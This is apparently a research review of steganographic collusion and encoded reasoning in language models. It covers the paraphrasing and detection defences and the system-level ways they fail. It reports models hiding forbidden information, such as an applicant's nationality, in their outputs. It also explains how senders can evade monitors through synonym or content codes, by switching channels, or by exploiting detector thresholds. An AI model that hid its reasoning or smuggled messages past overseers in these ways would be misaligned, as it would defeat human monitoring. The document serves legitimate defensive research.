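The theory predicts a threshold, in hidden bits per round, below which detection is no better than chance. It assumes that sending more hidden bits generally makes the text differ more from innocent text. This is reasonable for agents that improvise a code in their prompts, but it fails for the perfectly secure schemes from the last section, which could stay hidden at rates above Ghanem's threshold.

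There is a little empirical evidence from a similar setting. Farquhar and colleagues trained two agents to bid against each other in a series of auctions, where they could sometimes exchange comments. No overseer penalised them. During training, the agents tried stating their bidding limits openly, hinting at them, and encoding them in the size of an opening bid. None of these habits lasted, and the agents went back to ordinary bidding, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to difficulties with the training set-up. The encoded bids still matter for the choice of overseer, because a detector that read only the agents' comments would have missed them.

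### The measurements that are missing

Ghanem's test plan is more useful than the placeholder results. It sets the detector's false-alarm rate at 1% or 0.1%, reports the catch rate after each round of adaptation, and never lets training and testing share an encoding. One proposed summary figure is the round by which the detector has lost half its advantage over chance. A study of transfer between overseers could adopt these rules and test the same encoded texts in several ways:

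| Overseer | What it learned from | What a low catch rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The detector used in training | Known encodings | The model learned to avoid this detector |
| Other existing detectors | Known encodings in the same kind of text | The code avoids traces that the detectors have in common |
| The same detectors on another subject | Known encodings in a different kind of text | Evasion or unfamiliar text, which only a test before training can separate |
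| A capable model with time to reason | General training | The code is hard to understand without examples |
| A newly trained detector | Texts from the finished model | The text is close to innocent text, or there were too few examples |

Each row would need the catch rate from before the penalty, since a rate that was already low can't fall much. The study should also report how many bits the receiver recovers, because a model that has stopped sending hidden messages will pass every detector. A second model, trained for equally long without a detector, would show how much of any decline in the catch rate comes from ordinary changes in style.

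The study would need several successful runs against each training detector, because one code might evade a second detector even if another doesn't. Runs can differ in whether they learn a code and in which one they learn, as Skaf and colleagues' runs did on the coin puzzle. The study would also need a lot of innocent text to set the detection threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 innocent texts produce only about ten false alarms, and with fewer texts the threshold becomes uncertain.

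## How much hidden information does paraphrasing remove?

A paraphraser can destroy a hidden message without finding it. For example, if the sender encodes information in the choice between "can" and "is able to", the receiver sees the paraphraser's choice instead of the sender's. This works even on a perfectly secure code, as long as the code depends on the wording.

The amount of hidden information that survives paraphrasing depends on how well the receiver can infer the original wording from the new wording. Suppose a choice between two phrases carries one bit, and a paraphraser keeps the sender's phrase 75% of the time and swaps it for the other 25% of the time. Each choice then carries about 0.19 bits, so ten choices carry about 2 bits and a hundred carry about 19. Swapping half the time would remove all the information, but always swapping would remove none, because the receiver could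 reverse every swap.

The developer must be able to trust the paraphraser, so Roger and Greenblatt want a model too weak to read the hidden message and copy it into the new text. They expect such a model to keep answer quality high, because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing one. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a weak paraphraser may miss important things, but a capable one, such as a copy of the sender, might collude with it.

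### A code taught by example

Before testing the defence, Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can hide a step of reasoning and use it. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's views. The user's biography revealed these views only indirectly, by giving the user's birth year and opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age. The model had to work out the election year before it could tell whether the user was liberal or conservative.

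One version, trained to answer immediately, agreed with the user 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Another version learned to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for an election year, and then to answer without any visible reasoning. It agreed with the user 80% of the time, averaged over six training runs, including the two that failed to learn the code properly.

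The improvement came from the link between the sentence and the year, not from the extra computation that more words give a model before it answers. The researchers checked this by training a third version to start with a random sentence from the same list, and it did no better than the version that answered immediately.

The experiment also shows that one bit of hidden information can be enough. The opening sentence identifies one of 18 years, which takes about 4.2 bits, but the final choice is between liberal and conservative, which takes only one bit.

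### Encode, rewrite, decode

In the main test, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that made a language model answer a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the answer, and another program tried to recover the bits from the new version. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after rewriting. Quality matters because training would remove an encoding that spoiled the answers, and developers would not use a paraphraser that spoiled them.

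The questions were 256 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 maths problems from AQUA-RAT. Two of the six encodings adapted methods for watermarking text, and the other four relied on instructions to the model, which was GPT-4 in most experiments. One version of the paraphraser kept all the information in the answer. The other was also given the question and kept only what was relevant to it, so a sender could not hide a message in an irrelevant remark.

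Paraphrasing reduced the hidden information to below 2 bits per answer in almost every case, and only the two encodings that degraded the answers most still carried more than 1 bit. Average answer length ranged from about 750 to 1,300 characters, depending on the model and the questions. At 750 characters, 2 bits per answer is about 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which is presumably the source of the paper's headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte.

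That figure depends on a second defence as well. Some encodings put the message in invented names, which a paraphraser tends to copy because it can't tell whether they are real. Suppose such a name carries *n* bits, and the receiver and the paraphraser each recognise it as a message with probability *q*, independently of each other. The message gets through if the receiver recognises it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly

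*n* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

With 30 bits and *q* = 0.5, that is 7.5 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a judge that penalised suspicious-looking answers. This ruled out the blatant versions, but a more cautious version still transmitted about 2 bits without a penalty.

Rewriting reduced performance by 8% on AlpacaEval and by very little on the maths problems. For maths, though, the judge rated only how good the reasoning seemed, not whether the final answer was correct. Another experiment tested whether the paraphraser was solving the problems itself. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote GPT-4's reasoning, the rewritten version kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. It scored better than reasoning GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from scratch, even when GPT-3.5-Turbo was given GPT-4's final answer as a hint.

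The paraphraser sometimes changed more than the wording. In one published example, the original answer gives the product of 1/52 and 1/4 as 1/20, and the paraphrase corrects this to 1/208. A user might welcome the correction, but an overseer who read only the paraphrase would not know that the model had made the mistake.

In October 2023, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite GPT-4's output added about 5% to the price. Waiting for the rewrite made each answer take about 50% longer, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

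### Three bits per kilobyte, a hundred times over

Roger and Greenblatt conclude that limiting hidden information to 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning "mostly useless". But models now write much longer chains of thought than they did in 2023. At the same rate, 100 kilobytes of reasoning could carry 300 hidden bits, enough to spell out about 37 characters at eight bits each.

They reply that developers can rewrite a long chain of thought in parts. The model writes a passage, the paraphraser rewrites it, and the model continues from the new version. If each passage is one kilobyte long, only about 3 hidden bits carry over from one passage to the next. That would be very restrictive for a model that needs to remember a dozen intermediate results before taking the next hidden step.

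The limit applies to each passage separately. Earlier passages stay in the model's context, so after fifty passages it could have about 150 hidden bits to draw on. The model could use these as slowly growing notes, but it could not do much hidden work on them in any one passage and keep the results.

Paraphrasing text in parts is less effective against collusion. The sender already has the information it wants to pass on, so the total it can send matters more than the amount per passage. If it sends a hundred one-kilobyte messages over a day, and an average of 3 hidden bits survive in each, the receiver can collect all 300 bits whether or not the paraphraser rewrites each message separately.

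The paraphraser also has to rewrite the text often. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes how a model could reason at length in encoded text and then state the result in plain language. Paraphrasing only at the end would destroy the hidden steps after the model had finished using them, and it would preserve the result, which is part of the text's meaning. The overseer would see the conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

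### What a faithful rewrite keeps

A paraphraser that preserves meaning also preserves any message in the meaning. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) states this as an inequality and credits the underlying result to Motwani and colleagues (2024). If the paraphraser works only from the meaning of a text, then

hidden information that survives ≤ H(meaning | public context)

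The right-hand side is how uncertain someone who knows the task but not the secret would be about what the text will mean. If a user asks for the product of two numbers, a short correct answer can mean only one thing, so the limit is close to zero. If the user asks for an example of a mammal and eight would do equally well, the sender can convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits by choosing among them. No faithful paraphraser can remove those bits, because replacing "otter" with "badger" would change the answer's meaning.

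Roger and Greenblatt note that a trusted paraphraser can fall short even when it understands the text, because it may be unable to produce an equally good alternative. For instance, it may suspect that a sender chose a particular illustration of an abstract idea for a hidden reason, but be too weak to write an answer around a different one. Their extreme case is a large prime number in cryptographic code, which the paraphraser may be unable to replace with another.

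The paraphraser may also not understand the text well enough to know what it can change. For example, if two steps in a program work in either order, their order can carry a bit. But the paraphraser may need to know the rest of the code thoroughly to be sure that swapping them won't break the program. Roger and Greenblatt did not test code or scientific papers, and expect that both might be harder to paraphrase.

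One proposal is to penalise the sender for text that is hard to paraphrase. A judge could expect the sender to use the standard example of a phenomenon, take a prime from a well-known library, and follow strict rules about the order of code. This reduces the sender's freedom, which limits the hidden information in the inequality. But it has the same problem as detectors, because a model trained against the judge can learn which unusual choices the judge accepts.

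The gap in ability between the paraphraser and the model whose text it rewrites may also grow. If only very weak models are safe to use as paraphrasers, and the models producing the text become much stronger, more of each text will be too complex for the paraphraser to rewrite accurately, and paraphrasing will do more damage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were close enough in ability for paraphrasing to preserve most of the quality, at least on the maths problems.

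### Mild and strong rewriting

Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers on their six planted codes for an applicant's nationality. They instructed the first to preserve every detail and standardise the style, and the second to keep the content but disrupt every channel it could, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The receiver, which had predicted every loan decision correctly from the original summaries, then made its predictions from the paraphrased ones.

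| Where the code was | Receiver's accuracy after mild rewriting | Receiver's accuracy after strong rewriting | Summaries damaged by strong rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Formatting, second code | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Word choice | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Grammar | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Content, first code | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Content, second code | 100% | 100% | 14% |

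Mild rewriting erased only the grammar code. Strong rewriting worked much better against all the formatting and word-choice codes, but had almost no effect on the two content codes. The receiver can score about 70% from the applicants' finances alone, so middling scores are hard to interpret without comparing the receiver to the sentinel. After strong rewriting, the receiver's lead over the sentinel was 13 and 8 percentage points for the formatting codes, but 42 and 30 for the content codes.

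The 38% score for word choice is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the new wording must have misled the receiver more often than not, much like the hypothetical paraphraser that always swaps the two phrases. A receiver trained on paraphrased summaries might recover some of the information this one missed, so the scores are only a lower bound on how much survived.

A language model compared the rewritten summaries with their originals and found damaged content in 16% of them after strong rewriting, against 3% after mild rewriting. Some exact amounts became vague. Annual expenses became monthly expenses with the number unchanged, which made them twelve times as high. In one case, 12 years became "a decade and a half".

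These errors affected decisions even when there was no code to remove. On 2,000 ordinary summaries, strong rewriting lowered the sentinel's accuracy from 67% to 59% for applicants who should have been rejected, but raised it from 71% to 74% for those who should have been accepted. Anwar and colleagues explain that vague wording hid the high expenses and negative cash flow that usually lead to a rejection. A developer who used such a paraphraser for security would also unintentionally make the lender more likely to approve applicants.

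The researchers say their results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not that it always will. They introduced the codes through explicit examples, and a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might be less consistent and easier to disrupt. A loan summary also leaves a lot of freedom over what to mention and how to present it, more than a mathematical solution does.

These results don't contradict Roger and Greenblatt's, because the two experiments measured different things. Anwar and colleagues' sender needed to convey only one bit per summary (English or Welsh), and a defence that lets through up to 2 bits per answer doesn't rule that out. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is therefore reassuring about a model that has to hide a long calculation, but much less so about one that needs to tell another agent "buy" or "sell".

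### Why the order of moves matters

In Roger and Greenblatt's game, the paraphraser moves after the model's weights are frozen. They therefore excluded encodings that exploit a particular paraphraser's habits, because training the paraphraser could correct those habits. They used an ordinary model with instructions as their paraphraser and left training one to future work.

A developer could instead paraphrase during training, so that the model continues from rewritten reasoning or the receiver reads rewritten messages. Codes in the wording would then earn little or no reward, so training would not favour them.

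But training would still reward any code that survived paraphrasing. Before paraphrasing, all six of Anwar and colleagues' codes worked perfectly, so training would not have pushed a model that found the grammar code first towards another. If training had included the strong paraphraser, the grammar code would have been worthless, while the content codes would have kept almost all their value. A model trained through a paraphraser is trained to get information past a disturbance, unlike the networks that hid photographs in street maps.

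A model might not find such a code, because paraphrasing also removes easier codes that it could have learned first and built on. There is little evidence on this. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting messages cut the accuracy of an established channel between two agents from 98.8% to 45%. But all three pairs whose messages were rewritten from the first exchange still learned to communicate, with accuracies of 75% to 87.5%, compared with 100% without rewriting.

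Guessing would have given 25%, so paraphrasing did not completely close even the established channel. The experiment used only three pairs, and the models' weights stayed fixed, so they could adapt only through their memory of earlier exchanges. The result still suggests that a paraphraser should not be tested only on codes that developed without it. A developer who rewrites messages during training needs to measure the channel's remaining capacity afterwards, with a different paraphraser and new decoders.

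### Paraphrasers that know what to remove

Later work has looked for codes that survive ordinary paraphrasing. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that messages can survive in content that a faithful rewrite keeps. They then tested a defence in which the paraphraser is told which feature of the reasoning carries the message and must remove variation in that feature while preserving the rest.

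| Model | Messages recovered after ordinary rewriting | Messages recovered after informed rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 92% | 20% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% |

The falls range from 58 to 72 percentage points. The messages averaged between four and five bits, so a receiver that guessed would get roughly one in twenty completely right. The estimator from the section on hidden capacity gives about 4 bits per chain of thought after ordinary rewriting, and between 0.2 and 0.9 after informed rewriting. These estimates are approximate because the messages varied in length and some of the failed ones would have been partly correct.

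The test covered one feature, one set of science questions and three models. The defender must also know or guess what to flatten. The decoders from the measuring procedure described earlier could help, because any feature a successful decoder relies on is a candidate for removal. But the sender and receiver in Zhou and May's test did not adapt to the defence. If they could adapt, they might move the message to another feature. A paraphraser that flattened every feature that might carry a message would leave little for the overseer to read.

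Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, with three billion parameters, to work out for itself how to paraphrase reasoning that contained a code. They used the coin puzzle in which the model writing the reasoning has two code words for each side. The paraphraser earned reward for shrinking the steganographic gap and lost reward if the receiver did worse with the rewritten reasoning than with the original. Without that penalty, it could have closed the gap by deleting everything useful.

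| Paraphraser | Receiver's gain from the text | Sentinel's gain from the text | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Trained only to preserve the receiver's answers | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Trained to shrink the gap as well | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The sentinel's gain rose by 44 percentage points while the receiver's stayed the same. The trained paraphraser had turned the code into something the sentinel could use, so it worked more like a translator than like the other defences. The second row shows that training a paraphraser only to preserve the answers did not achieve this.

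Translation suits encoded reasoning, where the developer wants to know what the model is thinking and may be happy to let it continue. It is less suitable for collusion, because the forbidden information still reaches the receiver. It would help against collusion only if another overseer read the translated message before delivery and blocked it when necessary.

To calculate the reward, Anwar and colleagues needed a sentinel, questions with known answers, and a known receiver that they could run repeatedly. The method, like the gap itself, therefore can't be used against an unknown outside receiver. The code was also simple and did not change. Because the paraphraser was trained to shrink the gap for one sentinel, that sentinel's score is no longer an independent check that the new text is readable. A sentinel not used in the training would have to confirm this.

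## Why can a defence that works in isolation fail in a full system?

Most of the paraphrasing tests in the last section rewrote every text. Rewriting costs money and can damage what it rewrites, so a developer might prefer to run a detector on everything and rewrite only the texts it flags. The paraphraser then works only on messages that the detector has noticed:

share of messages stopped = share flagged × share of flagged messages that rewriting destroys

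If a detector flags only 1% of hidden messages and rewriting destroys 99% of those flagged, the system stops about 1% of all hidden messages. Dimgba and Williams found almost exactly this with StegoGuard-LM, a test framework that follows each hidden message through detection, rewriting and an attempt to decode what is left.

### Three planted channels

The test began with 160 answers on everyday and technical topics, written by two open models of about seven billion parameters. Dimgba and Williams hid messages in the answers in three ways. In the word-probability channel, the sender steered the model's choice among its most likely next tokens, so every token carried one bit and a short answer carried about 64. In the synonym channel, the sender swapped a few words for near-equivalents, which gave one to four bits per answer. In the third channel, the sender inserted invisible characters.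 This channel served as a control because a simple scanner can find them and a program can delete them.

Every message had to decode perfectly before any defence ran, because a faulty encoder could otherwise have been mistaken for a successful defence. About a third of the answers had no suitable place for a synonym. The main comparison uses the 104 answers that could carry all three kinds of message, along with their three encoded versions.

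The detector relied mainly on how predictable a text was to two other small language models, and Dimgba and Williams tested it on topics that were not in its training data. When a model with two billion parameters rewrote every text, it destroyed all 104 word-probability messages and 103 of the 104 synonym messages. When it rewrote only the texts that the detector flagged, with the detector set for about 1% false alarms, it stopped one synonym message. With a more sensitive setting, it stopped 72 but also rewrote 35 of the 104 innocent answers.

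A better paraphraser would not have helped at the strict setting, because the detector had flagged only one synonym message and the existing paraphraser had already destroyed it.

### What the average score hid

Together, the detector and the scanner for invisible characters had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.90, which looked good. AUROC is a common summary of a detector's overall performance. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen text with a hidden message a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent text. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

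| Texts | AUROC | Flagged at the strict setting | Flagged at the sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-probability messages | 0.99 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Synonym messages | 0.73 | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.00 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| All hidden messages | 0.90 | 156 of 312 | 280 of 312 |
| Innocent answers | – | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

The 0.90 is the average of the three channel scores, because each channel contributed the same number of texts. It measures how well the detector does against a sender who picks a channel at random. The detector would score 0.73 against a sender who always used synonyms, and would always catch one who used invisible characters. Training a separate detector for synonyms alone raised the score only to 0.74, so synonyms were hard to detect mainly because they change the text so little.

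Even for a single channel, the AUROC is a poor guide to how well the detector works at a particular threshold, because it summarises performance across all of them. At a strict threshold, where only the most suspicious texts are flagged, the detector flagged synonym messages exactly as often as innocent answers.

Counting missed messages can also mislead, because some carry far more information than others. The detector did far better on the word-probability channel, but at the strict setting it still missed 53 of those messages, which carried at least 56 bits each, or at least 2,968 bits in total. The 103 synonym messages it missed carried at most 412 bits in total. The word-probability channel is therefore the greater concern for stolen passwords, despite its better detection score, while both channels are a concern for a short signal such as "buy" or "sell".

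Published examples of the word-probability texts also contain misspellings and capital letters in the middle of words, which a human reader would notice. A sender who used one of the perfectly secure schemes described earlier would leave no such traces, so the score of 0.99 applies to this encoder and not to word-probability channels in general.

### Flags that nobody acts on

A system can also fail by detecting a message and letting it through. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for the messages that software agents send. The paper comes from the company that makes the filter, so its results need independent confirmation, but the design shows the problem clearly.

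By default, the filter makes changes that should not affect what a reader sees, such as deleting invisible characters, but only logs its findings about wording, because rewriting could disturb legitimate messages. In Metere's test, which ran 20 trials per channel, the filter flagged every text with a message hidden in synonyms, but the receiver still got every bit. With rewriting switched on, the receiver got nothing. Metere built both the encoders and the filter, so a sender who used synonyms unknown to the filter might do better.

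The clean-up step may damage legitimate text. Persian uses one of these invisible characters in ordinary spelling, although Metere considers such characters to have no legitimate use in agents' text. Dimgba and Williams recommend testing any deletion rule on multilingual text.

Ordinary software faults can also weaken a defence. Metere's filter can use a language model to rephrase messages, but if that model is unavailable, the message goes out unchanged. This keeps the agents working during an outage, but a test of the paraphraser alone would overstate the protection the system has when the paraphraser is overloaded or offline.

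### Senders who switch channels

Uneven protection gives a sender a reason to look for the weakest channel. Dimgba and Williams tested this on 48 answers over four rounds, with the detector at the sensitive setting. Half the senders started with word probabilities and half with synonyms. After each round, the sender learned whether its complete message had arrived. If it had, the sender kept the same text. If not, the sender followed one of three rules:

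| Rule after a failure | Bits delivered in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same text again | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Try another version in the same channel | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Switch to the other channel | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Every message that arrived intact used synonyms. The 24 senders who started with word probabilities all failed in the first round, so the third rule switched them to synonyms, where some messages could get through. By the last round, 12 of the 48 senders who could switch had delivered a message, compared with 6 of those who repeated the same text.

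The increase from 10 to 19 bits is less impressive than it sounds. Each channel had its own prepared message, so a sender who switched channels replaced a message of at least 56 bits with a different one of one to four bits. In the last round, only 6 of the 48 answers did better with switching, and the other 42 tied. If switching made no difference, six differing answers would all differ in the same direction about 3% of the time. Dimgba and Williams made 27 such comparisons for each outcome, and none stayed statistically significant after they corrected for that number. Because so few answers differed, the test had little chance of showing whether switching helps.

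The senders in this test followed fixed rules and did no learning. They chose from at most ten prepared versions per channel, and 28 of the 48 answers had only one synonym version. The test therefore doesn't show what a model would do under training. A trained model might find a better encoding than any of the prepared versions, or it might never find the synonym channel. The detector also had an unrealistic advantage, because its training data included most of the original answers and their first encoded versions.

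Which channel is weakest also depends on the detector's setting. No messages got through the word-probability channel at the sensitive setting, but about half did at the strict setting, so a sender with a long message would have had good reason to keep using that channel.

Randomly varying how the paraphraser rewrote texts, to stop senders from adapting to it, made no clear difference. Senders who switched channels delivered 20 bits in the last round, compared with 19 against a fixed paraphraser. The paraphraser rewrites only the texts that the detector passes to it, so randomising it can't affect the rest.

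### Partial messages and failed decoding

A decoder may return some bits from a rewritten text even if the rewriting has destroyed the message. After Dimgba and Williams rewrote the word-probability texts, their decoder returned 946 bits that they could compare with the originals. It got 469 of them (49.6%) right, about as many as random guessing would.

The result for random rewriting is harder to interpret. The decoder got 1,067 of 1,968 bits right, or 54.2%. If the bits were independent, chance would produce a result that far from 50% less than once in a thousand tries. But the figure combines three rewrites of each answer, and bits from the same text may tend to be right or wrong together, so a few texts could account for the excess. Dimgba and Williams do not claim that the result shows leakage. Showing that would take an analysis by text instead of by bit, or evidence that a receiver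 can get something useful from the rewritten answers.

A receiver's failure to recover the whole message is weak evidence of safety. A message with a single wrong bit counts as blocked, although the receiver still gets most of it, as in the example from the section on hidden capacity. The decoder for the word-probability channel was also easily defeated. In one published example, it stopped at the first word of the rewritten text because that word did not fit the code. A more tolerant decoder, or redundancy added by the sender, might let the receiver recover more.

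The count of 103 out of 104 therefore means that one particular decoder failed to read 103 messages. The count is probably close to accurate for synonyms, since a message of one to four bits has little room for partial success, but it is less informative about the longer messages.

### Rare messages and false alarms

Three quarters of the texts in the main comparison contained a hidden message. Such messages are presumably rare in real traffic, so a larger share of alerts would be false alarms, even if the detector performed as well as it did in the test.

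Suppose one text in 1,000 hides a message, and the detector catches 50% of messages and flags 1% of innocent texts, which are roughly its rates at the strict setting across all three channels. Among 100,000 texts, it flags 50 of the 100 that contain messages and 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Of these 1,049 alerts, 50 are real, or about one in 21.

In general, if *b* is the share of texts that hide a message, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

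share of alerts that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, the false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. If the detector in the example caught every message, still only one in 11 of its alerts would be correct. If it caught half the messages but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one in three alerts would be correct.

Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to lose faith in a system whose alarms were wrong half the time. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills,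 because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in tests of detectors for AI agents. A detector with an AUROC of 0.88 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks. The share of alerts that were real was about 12% when the innocent cases were ordinary, but only 4% when all of them resembled attacks. An overseer looking for hidden messages could similarly raise false alerts on innocent texts with unusual wording.

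*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle. This is sensible if a person reads each alert. But it can push the threshold towards the strict setting, where the detector in StegoGuard-LM missed nearly all the synonym messages.

If an alert triggers automatic rewriting instead, nobody has to read it, and a false alarm causes only one unnecessary rewrite. The table applies the measured rates to 100,000 texts, of which 100 hide a synonym message.

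| Policy | Messages stopped | Innocent texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every text | 99 | 99,900 |
| Rewrite flagged texts, sensitive setting | 69 | about 33,600 |
| Rewrite flagged texts, strict setting | 1 | about 960 |

The strict policy requires few rewrites, but against synonyms it does no better than rewriting 1% of texts at random. For each innocent text rewritten, the sensitive policy stops about twice as many messages as rewriting everything would. These figures are rough, because one false alarm among 104 innocent answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would mean about 5,000 unnecessary rewrites in the bottom row.

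### Messages between agents

Agents that work together may exchange hundreds of messages on one task, so small error rates add up. If each innocent message has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and alarms occur independently, 63% of tasks with 100 innocent messages would contain at least one false alarm. In practice alarms tend to cluster, which lowers this share only a little. One detector in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) flagged 59% of episodes, compared with about 69% if its flags had been independent. A rule that stopped the whole task at the first flag would still have stopped most episodes.

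Rewriting everything avoids these decisions but puts a paraphraser between every pair of agents. Each agent has to wait for the rewritten message before it can act, so both delays and damage to the messages accumulate in a task with many handovers. In the loan experiment from the last section, mild rewriting damaged 3% of summaries and strong rewriting 16%. If rewriting damaged instructions independently at the same rates, a chain of 20 messages would contain at least one damaged instruction 46% of the time with mild rewriting and 97% with strong rewriting.

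*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of paraphrasing on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The agents tried to program five simple games, ten times each. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 50 attempts succeeded fully. This fell to 4 when a paraphraser rewrote the agents' messages one at a time, and to 3 when it also took the context into account. Outright failures rose from 16 to 30 and 33, respectively. The agents were not very good at the task even without paraphrasing, and a newer paraphraser might do less harm, but the loss is too large to dismiss as noise.

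Similarity scores can hide such damage. In StegoGuard-LM's four-round test, innocent answers had an average similarity of 0.987 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Two thirds of them had not been rewritten, and the rewritten ones averaged 0.960. Dimgba and Williams took these scores from the same model that did the rewriting, and point out that the scores can't establish whether facts or program code survived. In one published example, the paraphraser dropped advice to balance academic work with personal life and added advice to take breaks. That change would matter little to a student, but a similar change to a list of instructions would make an agent do something different.

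If rewriting every message is impractical, developers could rewrite all messages on only the few links where a leak would do most harm, such as the one between an assistant that has read a client's accounts and an assistant that trades. Protection on those links would no longer depend on a detector, and the other agents' work would not be disrupted. The developer would still have to check whether the two assistants could reach each other through a third agent or a shared file, because a sender could use an unprotected route to bypass the paraphraser.

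## What can limit hidden messages besides detection and paraphrasing?

Detectors and paraphrasers work on text the model has already written. A developer can also act earlier, by changing what training rewards or by restricting the model's choice of words. A developer with access to the model can also look for the message in the network's internal calculations instead of in the text.

### Keeping the overseer out of the reward

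Anwar and colleagues say a model's motive for hiding its reasoning is to avoid a penalty for forbidden thoughts while still benefiting from them. Without the penalty, that motive disappears. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training frontier models apply this idea. They recommend hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders, the programs that score its attempts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Other overseers can still read the reasoning and report problems, but their verdicts don't change the model's weights.

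The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and are partly a statement of intent. OpenAI wants to build them into safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough), which it calls "an aspirational north star" in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

The rule is simple, but developers have found it hard to follow. Redwood Research cites Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error of this kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

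In the worked example with encodings A and B, if the penalty of 0.5 per flag applied to only 8% of attempts, the average penalty per flag would be 0.04. Encoding A would earn about 0.86 and encoding B about 0.90, so training would still favour B, which the overseer rarely flags, but the difference would be less than a tenth of what it was. The error could do this kind of harm only if the exposed reasoning affected the reward.

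Training against a grader that sees only the final answer can still change a model's reasoning. In an invented example, a model earns 1 for completing a task and loses 1 if the grader spots cheating in the answer. The grader catches the cheating 40% of the time when the model plans it openly in its reasoning, but only 20% of the time when the reasoning doesn't mention it, perhaps because the model then writes the answer in the same innocent tone. The average reward is 0.6 with open planning and 0.8 without it, so training favours leaving the plan out of the reasoning. The same weights also produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit of leaving something out of one may spread to the other.

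A result from the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that removing the penalty isn't always enough. In one version, they reversed the sign of the overseer's term by mistake and so rewarded the model for mentioning the applicant's nationality. The model still left the nationality out and encoded it in its summaries. They think it was probably reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, and that this shaped what it tried. This is a single observation, but it suggests that a model that has learned elsewhere to avoid a topic may hide it even when nothing in the current training run asks it to.

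Developers therefore need to check whether the reasoning is still informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates this during training and before deployment.

The main drawback is that developers lose a convenient way to correct reasoning they dislike. The rule also does little about collusion, because a message to another agent is an output, and developers usually have good reasons to penalise an output that leaks a client's accounts.

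### Rewarding each step on approval

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) proposes removing the incentive in a different way, by keeping the penalty and taking away the benefit.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for what happens later. In the loan experiment, a correct decision also reinforced the summary that led to it, including any hint of nationality that had helped. Stepwise approval trains each step only on its own reward. An overseer, without seeing the outcome, adds a judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, so that the model still learns to plan ahead.

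In the worked example, the sender then no longer earns anything from the receiver's success. With a penalty of 0.5 per flag, and assuming that the overseer finds all three texts equally useful, the comparison changes as follows:

| What the assistant writes | Flag rate | Reward with credit for the later result | Reward for the message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding A | 90% | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Encoding B | 10% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
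| Innocent text | 2% | 0.59 | −0.01 |

Innocent text now scores higher than any encoding that the overseer flags more often, however small the penalty. An encoding that it flags exactly as often as innocent text would score the same, so training would give the model no reason to learn it or to drop it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method in general removes an incentive for bad behaviour, but that a model that has learned the behaviour in some other way can keep it.

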